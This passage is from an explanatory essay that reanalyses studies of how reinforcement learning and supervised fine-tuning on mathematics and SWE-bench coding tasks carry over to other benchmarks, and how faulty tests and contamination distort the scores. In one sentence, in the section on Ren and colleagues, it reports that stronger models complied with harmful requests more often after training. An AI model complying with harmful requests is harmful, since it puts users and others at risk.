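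To separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model, the researchers used both methods on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote worked solutions, and the smaller model learned to imitate those with correct final answers. For RL, the smaller model attempted each problem 16 times and earned a reward only for a correct answer. Training went through the problems about one and a half times with both methods. Qwen3-32B can reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer more directly, so the researchers trained a separate SFT model on each kind of solution. The table shows the one trained on long reasoning. All figures are percentages.

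| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | contest mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | mathematics problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
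| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | questions in a dialogue | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two trained models have similar scores on AIME and MATH500, but the RL model scores 19 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 28 points higher on IFEval. Models with similar mathematics scores can therefore differ greatly in general ability, depending on how they were trained. If the mathematics score is meant to measure general reasoning, this is a failure of measurement invariance. In this case, though, the model trained on verifiable rewards has the broader abilities.

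The SFT model's collapse on the last four tests probably exaggerates how much ability it lost. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B, which scored 70.7% on HaluEval and 44.1% on CoQA with thinking off, but only 5.5% and 2.6% with thinking on. Switching modes does not erase a model's knowledge, so most of that difference must come from how it responds, for example by writing at length where the scoring program expects a short answer. The SFT model had been trained to imitate responses of the thinking kind. When the researchers asked it for a resignation email, it produced thousands of repetitive tokens about how to interpret the instructions. Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, however, because the SFT model trained on direct solutions did almost as badly on HaluEval, at 3.3%.

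### Measuring transfer with an index

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer in a single number. They first calculate a relative gain for each benchmark:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

They then average these gains within each group of four benchmarks and compare the averages:

Transferability Index = (average relative gain in the other group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

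An index of 100 means that scores in the other group rose by the same proportion as scores in mathematics. Any index above zero counts as positive transfer.

The RL model's relative gains in mathematics are 328% and 309% on the two AIME contests, 45% on MATH500 and 21% on OlympiadBench, an average of 176%. On other reasoning, they are 35% on GPQA, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 511% on ACPBench and 7% on HeadQA, an average of 148%. The index is therefore 148 ÷ 176 × 100, or about 84. The paper prints 79.6, which is the result of using gains in percentage points in place of relative gains. The same substitution produces the 68.6 that it prints for the SFT model, whose index under the stated definition is 85.7. (The paper also gives the RL model's average score on other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores in the table average 51.0.)

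Under the stated definition, SFT transfers to other reasoning slightly better than RL, even though the SFT model got worse at LiveCodeBench and HeadQA. This is because the base model scored only 10.7% on ACPBench, so a rise of 55 points becomes a relative gain of 511%, which outweighs the other three tests combined. CoQA has a similar effect on the non-reasoning group, where a rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a gain of 182%. This table shows the index with and without those two benchmarks, calculated in both ways from the published scores.

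| Group of benchmarks | RL, relative | RL, points | SFT, relative | SFT, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, all four | 83.9 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 68.6 |
| Other reasoning, no ACPBench | 15.0 | 36.4 | −0.5 | 4.1 |
| Non-reasoning, all four | 29.3 | 28.9 | −41.2 | −111.0 |
| Non-reasoning, no CoQA | 4.6 | 15.4 | −37.4 | −135.4 |

A starting score of 10.7% is suspiciously low. The researchers used only ACPBench's multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would score higher even with nine options per question. The base model probably knew more about planning than its score suggests but often failed to give an answer in a form that the scoring program could read. Training on mathematics would teach it to finish with a clear answer, and its score would then jump without any improvement in planning. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance. Reporting the gain relative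 to the starting score magnifies the problem, because the format failures also lower that starting score.

AIME's low starting scores also distort the index in the other direction, because they inflate the average gain in mathematics and make transfer look smaller. So 36 may describe the RL model's transfer to science, programming and healthcare questions better than 15 does. Both are well below 84 and still favour RL over SFT. The index is least reliable when a model hardly improves at mathematics. Of the three models, the SFT model trained on direct solutions gained the least in mathematics, and its index of 741.5 for other reasoning is the highest in the study.

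Scores for the base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also differ between studies. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 77.8% on MATH500 and 54.7% on HaluEval, while Huan and colleagues measured 60.4% and 35.7%. If the base model's true score on MATH500 is 77.8%, the RL model's 87.8% is a gain of 10 points rather than 27.

### Imitation and the model's own attempts

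Besides the reward, SFT and RL differ in the text that the model learns from. In SFT, the model imitates text, much of which it would have been unlikely to write itself, whereas RL reinforces only responses that it already had some tendency to produce. Training on data that the model generates itself, called on-policy data, can raise the mathematics score while changing little else.

Huan and colleagues measured this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge. Between the base model and the RL model, it was 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval. Between the base model and the SFT model trained on direct solutions, it was 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.283 on IFEval. They also counted how many tokens in a response the base model would have ranked differently. In a puzzle about the weights of imaginary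 creatures, the RL model's solution contained 15 such tokens, mainly words that organize an argument, such as "define" and "add". The SFT model's solution contained 390, many of them "wait" and "alternatively".

Their evidence from inside the model is less convincing. They measured how far training moved the average position of the model's internal activations. On mathematics, the RL model moved less than half as far as the SFT model trained on long reasoning (8.5 against 19.2). On non-reasoning tasks, where one model gained and the other collapsed, the two models moved almost equally far (36.9 against 38.2). Because the measure barely distinguishes the models on those tasks, it can't explain why their scores diverged.

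The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference puts less emphasis on RL. It identifies on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, as the key mechanism behind transfer, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) supports this explanation. It adds on-policy data to SFT and reports consistently better results than ordinary SFT in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. If the explanation is right, automatic checking itself accounts for little of the RL model's breadth, and mainly makes it practical to train a model on its own outputs.

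Small changes are a better explanation for a model keeping old skills than for it gaining new ones. The RL model kept its skill on IFEval, where its score moved from 69.2% to 70.0%, but its 15-point gain on GPQA needs another explanation. Ren and colleagues offer one, and also show that part of SFT's poor record comes from stopping training too early.

The second study trained Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the results roughly matched those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. As training continued to eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting level. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. All three gains are larger than those of Huan and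 colleagues' RL model. Repetition mattered more than variety. With the same number of training steps and batch size, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

This shows that the 2025 comparison measured SFT near its worst point. But it does not establish that SFT outperforms RL, because Ren and colleagues trained no RL model for comparison and a longer RL run might also have gained more.

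Ren and colleagues then changed the training data to find out what was transferring. When they deleted the long reasoning and kept only the final solutions, GPQA scores rose by 4 points instead of 19. When they kept the long reasoning but replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, GPQA scores rose by 9 points and AIME 2024 scores rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Countdown contains no graduate-level science, so the model most likely learned to check its work and back out of dead ends. Training with a narrow reward could improve a broad skill through the same habits, but here the model learned them from a stronger model's examples. Given identical data, weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. The stronger models also complied with harmful requests more often after training.

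### Eighteen released models and three small ones

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects. The version presented at the ICLR conference compares 18 released RL models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks. Four benchmarks cover mathematics, seven cover programming, and five cover what is described as knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points on benchmarks from the domains of their RL training and lost 3.19 points on the rest.

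Both averages depend heavily on a few models. Two versions of a programming model called Absolute Zero Reasoner, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, gained 30 and 25 points in their own domain. Without them, the other 16 models lost an average of 0.2 points in the domains they were trained on. Outside the training domains, three models each fell by more than 23 points, and without them the other 15 gained an average of 1.3. Leaving out only the worst results would be unfair, since one of the remaining models gained 24 points, so the median is a better guide. The median change was a gain of 1.7 points inside the training domains and a loss of 2.5 outside them.

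Answer format seems to explain some of the largest score changes here too. The starting model for the 14-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 5.0% on MBPP, a set of easy programming exercises, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 67.3%. Since the larger model is unlikely to have been so much worse at easy exercises, many of its answers probably never reached the tests in usable form, a problem that RL probably fixed.

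The 7-billion version shows how the weighting can mislead. It improved on six of the nine benchmarks outside programming, and its score on the word problems of GSM8K went from 11.4% to 80.1%. Hu and colleagues nonetheless record an average loss of 23.3 points. They weight each benchmark by its number of questions, and the model's fall from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench, a very large collection of legal tasks, outweighs everything else. (A second table in the paper puts the same loss at 38.8 points.)

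Five of the 18 models share a starting point, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which makes them easier to compare. They gained 3.3 points on average in their training domains and lost 0.3 elsewhere. Results varied even among the three trained only on mathematics. DeepScaleR improved on four of the five knowledge-intensive benchmarks, and Open-RS3 got worse on four of them. Whether mathematics training helps in law or medicine depends on details of the training, not just its subject.

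The researchers also ran their own experiment from that starting model. They trained three copies with the same algorithm and settings, each on 40,000 problems of one kind: mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive questions. The table gives the change in percentage points on nine of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Mathematics training | Programming training | Knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|
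| AIME 2024 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| GSM8K | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| LegalBench (law) | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |

Mathematics training raised scores on six of the seven programming benchmarks, but programming training did not help with mathematics. The released models trained on programming did improve at mathematics, by an average of 15 points, but that figure comes mainly from the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero Reasoner's gain on GSM8K. The average also leaves out the largest models in the study.

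Hu and colleagues conclude that skill in mathematics and programming does not carry over to law, finance and medicine. The table supports this to the extent that it shows no consistent improvement. But all three copies, whatever subject they were trained on, got worse on FinBench and MedQA and better on PubMedQA, and the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions lost the most on FinBench. Something common to the three runs, such as a change in how the model lays out or ends its answers, would explain this pattern better than a conflict between mathematical and legal or financial thinking.

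Knowledge training also failed to improve results in its own domain. The copy's average reward rose by 71% during training, so it learned to answer questions like the ones it practised on, yet it did not improve on law and got worse on finance. Hu and colleagues infer that such subjects have no shared template for reasoning. The same copy improved on all four mathematics benchmarks, and the researchers suggest that less structured reasoning contains the structured kind. The released models offer weaker evidence for this kind of transfer. The most striking example is an Nvidia model whose AIME 2024 score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%, although the study lists only instruction following as the subject of its RL training. The comparison does not separate the effect of RL from that of anything else the developers did between the two releases.

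To test whether similar reasoning explains the transfer, Hu and colleagues had one language model solve 1,470 of the benchmark tasks and another label each step of its solutions as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps between domains, using a measure that is zero when the mixes are identical. Mathematics and programming differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks by 0.29, and programming and knowledge-intensive tasks by 0.69. The small difference between mathematics and programming fits the transfer from the first to the second. It can't explain why transfer would run in only one direction, because the measure gives the same value in both directions.

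Longer training did not bring the recovery that Ren and colleagues saw with SFT. In a mathematics run checked every 100 steps, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points at step 100 to 4.7 at step 1,200, while the loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 to 1.5. This is the study's clearest evidence of performance on the trained tasks diverging from performance on other tasks. The changes are small, and the loss came from one small model.

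### Why the conclusions differ

The starting models account for much of the difference. Huan and colleagues trained a base model that had not been taught to answer questions, and its AIME 2024 score rose by 43 points. The score rose by only 4 points for Hu and colleagues, whose starting model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Such a small improvement in mathematics left little to transfer to other subjects. Huan and colleagues' RL model gained 36 points on science, programming and healthcare questions for every 100 it gained in mathematics. At that rate, the 3.1-point mathematics gain of Hu and colleagues' small model would add about one point elsewhere, which a seven-point fall on FinBench would easily hide.

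The choice of tests matters as much. Both studies found that mathematics training improved programming. Huan and colleagues used only one test of specialist knowledge, HeadQA, on which the RL model gained 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues found small changes in both directions on their two medical tests. Huan and colleagues base their case for wide transfer on science, programming and planning, while Hu and colleagues base their case against it on law, finance and medicine. The evidence for transfer is fairly good if "reasoning" means working through a problem that contains most of the information needed to solve it, but neither study found much transfer to judgement that depends on specialist knowledge.

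The choice of metrics widened the disagreement. Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index gives every benchmark equal weight and magnifies gains from low starting scores, while Hu and colleagues gave most weight to the largest benchmark. For the copy that Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics, the index gives a score of 207 for transfer to programming, mainly because the copy's score on one very hard benchmark rose from 2.4% to 3.4%. The index gives −67 for transfer to knowledge-intensive tasks. These calculations leave out one programming benchmark with a starting score of zero. Hu and colleagues also emphasize the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain, which differs from transfer. When they repeated the mathematics training on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They count this as further evidence of poor generalization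 because the gap is still about five points, but the gain elsewhere was statistically significant.

The effect of model size is harder to judge because the two experiments' models, with 14 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, also differed in many other ways. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models don't pick up transferable habits, which would favour the larger model. Hu and colleagues saw no improvement in transfer with size among the released models, but this comparison is weak because some of the larger versions had different kinds of starting model.

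Both studies are also limited because they varied the subject of their tests much more than the method. Almost every benchmark in both has an answer key or a set of automatic checks, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms, they measured many traits with nearly one method. A rise on GPQA after mathematics training is good evidence that the gain reached another subject, but it provides little evidence about work that no program can grade.

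### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of the experiment in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model of intermediate size. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with automatically checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a piece of code's output or input) and questions about tables. They trained a separate copy of the model on 3,000 problems from each domain and tested every copy on all six. The table gives the gains over the base model in percentage points. The last column averages the gains of the five copies trained on other domains.

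| Tested on | Trained on the same domain | Trained on mathematics | Trained on other domains (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +17.0 | +17.0 | +10.6 |
| Programming | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.2 |
| Science | +3.7 | +5.2 | +6.3 |
| Logic | +25.4 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Simulation | +8.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Tables | +23.2 | +2.7 | +4.3 |

Mathematics training helped a little everywhere, but on logic puzzles and tables it produced only a small fraction of the gain from direct practice. Mathematics scores rose 17 points and logic scores rose 1.5, so inferring a similar rise in "reasoning" from the mathematics result would greatly overstate the improvement in logic.

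In the first row, mathematics scores rose substantially after training on almost anything. Science problems raised them by 16.5 points, nearly as much as mathematics problems did, and questions about tables raised them by 11.5. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base model's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so almost any RL brings out existing abilities in those subjects, while logic, simulation and tables require the model to learn something new. They infer this from the pattern of gains, without measuring what was in the pretraining data. Benchmark problems in the Qwen models' training data could also contribute to this pattern. Either way, a rise in mathematics scores is weaker evidence of new skill than a rise in logic scores would be, because training on almost any subject can produce it.

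The grid contains no losses, unlike Hu and colleagues' results. The two studies used different models, but they also chose which version of each model to report in different ways. Cheng and colleagues tested each copy every ten steps on 13 tasks from across the domains and kept the version with the best average. If a copy improved in its own domain while getting worse in others, this method would select a version from before most of the decline. Hu and colleagues trained for a fixed period and reported the final version.

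A model trained on all six domains together matched or nearly matched models trained on each domain separately. It gained 19.5 points in mathematics, 23.7 in logic and 21.7 on tables. The combined set had six times as many problems as any single-domain set, which may have helped. Hu and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 problems when they mixed their three domains, and the resulting model improved at programming but lost 3.6 points in mathematics.

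Cheng and colleagues also found that filtering problems by difficulty, which removes those too easy to teach the model much, improved performance within the training domain but harmed transfer to others. A developer who chose training data by its effect on mathematics benchmarks would adopt this filter, and those benchmarks would not measure the harm to other domains.

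## Coding: from fixing GitHub issues to other programming work

Both studies of mathematics training tested whether it carried over to programming. Developers also train models for programming directly, and they often measure the result with SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, this benchmark has 500 problems, each based on an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a bug report or request posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

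The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a program then runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company chose the problems in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to each, and remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

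A SWE-bench score is the share of GitHub issues that a model resolves, but people often cite it as evidence of general programming ability. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) trace one example in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. Alibaba's Qwen team reported results for its Qwen3-Coder model on eight coding benchmarks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and described the results as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Another company then compared the model's 67% on SWE-bench with 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on its blog and announced that Chinese models were "winning".

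### Other work on the same code

Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the programming-tools company JetBrains, tested whether training for SWE-bench improves other programming work. They built their tasks from Django, a toolkit for making websites, which supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They selected 359 methods (functions that belong to a class of objects) from an April 2022 version and asked models to write a method from a description, complete one from its first half, or find and repair a broken one using the error messages. They checked the results with Django's own tests. They also used 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench.

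Django is a favorable place to test for transfer because it supplies almost half of SWE-bench. If training for the benchmark teaches a model to understand and change a large body of code, the model should also get better at other work on Django. A failure to improve there is therefore stronger evidence of narrowing than a failure in an unfamiliar project or programming language would be.

The researchers compared seven published models with the models their developers had started from. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The SWE-bench figures come from the developers' own reports.

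| Model | Starting model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
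| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

SWE-bench scores rose by 13 to 33 points, but 18 of the 28 score changes on the other four benchmarks were losses. Six of the ten gains were in writing methods, and only DeepSWE-Preview improved at completing or repairing them. The paper states that five of the seven models got worse on most of the four benchmarks, but its scores show this for only four models, because the two R2EGym models each had two gains and two losses.

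Counting losses overstates how widespread the damage was, because SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B account for 87% of the net loss on the Django tasks. The other five models lost an average of only 1.6 points. The same two models sometimes failed to follow the instructions for formatting answers. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for example, often wrapped its code in tags that the grading program could not read. Across all seven models, the researchers attribute 47.2% of the newly failed tasks to formatting or parsing problems and the rest to mistakes in the code itself. The evidence that the models failed to improve is therefore stronger than the evidence that they got worse.

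### What the models learned about using tools

The main experiment required models to answer in a single response, but developers had trained them to work as agents that search files, run commands and edit code over many steps. To see how much this difference mattered, Shibaev and colleagues repeated the method-writing task with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model take these actions, and allowed ten steps. These are the percentages of methods that each model wrote correctly.

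| Model | One response | Agent tools, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 8.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

With the tools, both trained models did far better than their starting models. The larger starting model wrote 64% of the methods when asked directly but only 9% through the agent program, so its low score with tools mostly reflects trouble using the program. Its score of 7.0% on SWE-bench, where models also work as agents, may understate its programming skill for the same reason. If so, a good part of the 33-point gain came from learning to operate the tools and finish within the step limit. The limit mattered even after training, since SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5% when allowed 75 steps.

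Whether this counts as a gain in coding ability depends on what "coding ability" is taken to include. The gain is real for someone who wants an agent to fix bugs unattended, since that requires using tools well. But the SWE-bench score would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the model now understands code better. The training seems to have mainly improved tool use (the method, in Campbell and Fiske's terms) rather than understanding of code (the trait).

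### The one model trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the seven models learned by imitating recorded solutions, so their results are only indirect evidence about verifiable rewards. DeepSWE-Preview is the exception. Together AI and Agentica trained it from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 software problems (*DeepSWE*, 2025). The model earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed the selected tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The developers left out problems from the projects in SWE-bench Verified, so this stage of training included no Django problems. The model's pass@1 on that benchmark still rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs, which shows some transfer to new projects.

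The trained model hardly changed on the other tasks. It wrote one more of the 359 Django methods correctly than the starting model did, completed three more and repaired 16 more. It solved three fewer of the 341 LiveCodeBench problems. Even the improvement in repair calls for some caution, because 89 of the 359 broken methods came from Qwen3-32B's own failed attempts, which may have put the starting model at a disadvantage.

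This agrees with Huan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves other skills better than imitation does, but it can't confirm that finding because DeepSWE-Preview also started from a different model than the other six. Shibaev and colleagues showed that imitation can narrow a model whatever the task. They fine-tuned separate copies of two Qwen models, each on worked examples of one Django job. Every copy improved by 5 to 23 points on the job it was trained on, but 13 of the 18 score changes on other jobs were losses.

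Together AI reports that DeepSWE-Preview learned to think through unusual inputs and to run a project's existing tests before submitting a patch. The company gives selected examples but does not measure how often this happens. If the model does have these habits, they are useful in much programming work, but the Django experiment could not have detected the habit of running tests because its models could not run code.

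The experiment has other limits. Each model had one attempt at each task, always choosing the most probable next token. A score near 50% on 359 methods has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of the changes of two or three points could be chance. The median test method is four lines long, so the tasks sample a small part of programming. The models have at most 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best current ones. For models of this kind, the study is good evidence that a model can improve greatly on SWE-bench and barely improve at related tasks.

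### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems audited.

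The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a problem from the project pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. One problem from the mathematics project SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the developers fixed all three together.

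The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and it now labels its page on the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out details they could know only from training. For at least some problems, all three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the problem description. This is unsurprising because the material is public, and these results don't show how much of any model's score depends on memory.

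Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A model is unlikely to guess the name `get_annotation` unless it has seen the original fix, so the faulty problem rewards exposure to the answer instead of skill. OpenAI noticed this with a Django problem whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

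Recent scores suggest that this is not rare. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) tested 18 recent models, and the best resolved 89.4%. Some of the excess may come from good guesses, since OpenAI called the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible" and did not say that all of them were impossible. But score differences between the top models are now hard to interpret as differences in skill.

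OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. Again, many tests were too strict, but human reviewers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests so weak that they let incomplete fixes pass.

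Overly strict tests and leaked answers cause construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't reflect programming ability. Benchmark makers can in principle remove both problems by repairing the tests and writing new problems in private, but the benchmark would still cover the same range of programming work.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

A patch can pass a perfect set of tests and still be poor work, because maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, also want code that others can read and extend. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that high-scoring models often write patches that maintainers would not accept. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would not accept roughly half of the patches that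 passed SWE-bench's tests.

In that review, published in March 2026, four active maintainers judged 296 patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, but ignored whether it included its own tests.

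Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so they also judged 47 of the original human patches that the projects had once accepted. They approved only 68% of these. Dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68% adjusts for this, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

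Some of the rejected patches did not properly solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed errors in behaviour. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. If the score is supposed to measure the ability to produce acceptable patches, both gaps in the tests are construct underrepresentation.

The models may be able to write acceptable code despite the review's results. Each had one try, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have removed many faults. Acceptance seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so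 models are also getting better at a part of the skill that the tests don't measure.

Judgements of code quality may partly reflect taste. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, avoided this problem by measuring whether later work on the code succeeds. They removed the bodies of some functions from a project and had an agent write replacements. They kept only cases where the new code passed the project's existing tests, as the human original did. They then gave the same agent a follow-up task, once starting from the human code and once from its own.

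They ran this comparison with four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents resolved fewer follow-up tasks when they built on agent code rather than human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where the two versions led to different outcomes, the human version led to success 64.3% of the time. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. The gap is modest, and the models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest. But the result shows that two pieces of code with the same test results can differ in ways that affect later work.

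*Needle in the Repo* (2026) found a similar gap with a benchmark that checks the structure of code as well as its behaviour. Of 483 attempts, 64 (13.3%) behaved correctly but had the wrong structure, which made the code harder to extend or test safely.

Goel and colleagues give a more favourable picture of current models. They took patches that had passed, removed one block of changes at a time, and counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but most of the extra lines on SWE-bench Verified were tests and documentation. On average, 88.7% of the agents' blocks of code were needed, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. This small advantage depends on the tests, which miss some useful code. Under a stricter check that also compared how the code behaved on other inputs, the developers' share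 was 4.5 points higher than the agents'.

Across the 18 models, the share of needed code was almost unrelated to the SWE-bench Verified score (a rank correlation of −0.10). On DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger programming tasks (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-Preview), the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. SWE-bench Verified scores would therefore help little in choosing a model that leaves less unneeded code, and relying on DeepSWE scores might lead a buyer to one that leaves more.

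Benchmark makers can measure more of what maintainers want, but this takes a lot of work. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks written by more than 20 maintainers. Each task took over 40 hours to prepare. Besides running tests, the grading checks whether a patch changes only what it needs to, and a language model judges matters such as style against the maintainers' criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

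One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, but the code would break if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, so the patch fails. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, this model scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are not directly comparable with those on SWE-bench, because the tasks are harder and the grading is stricter. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

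These studies are good evidence that test-based benchmarks were narrow from the start, but much weaker evidence that verifiable-reward training made them narrower, because none of them compared the quality of a model's code before and after such training.

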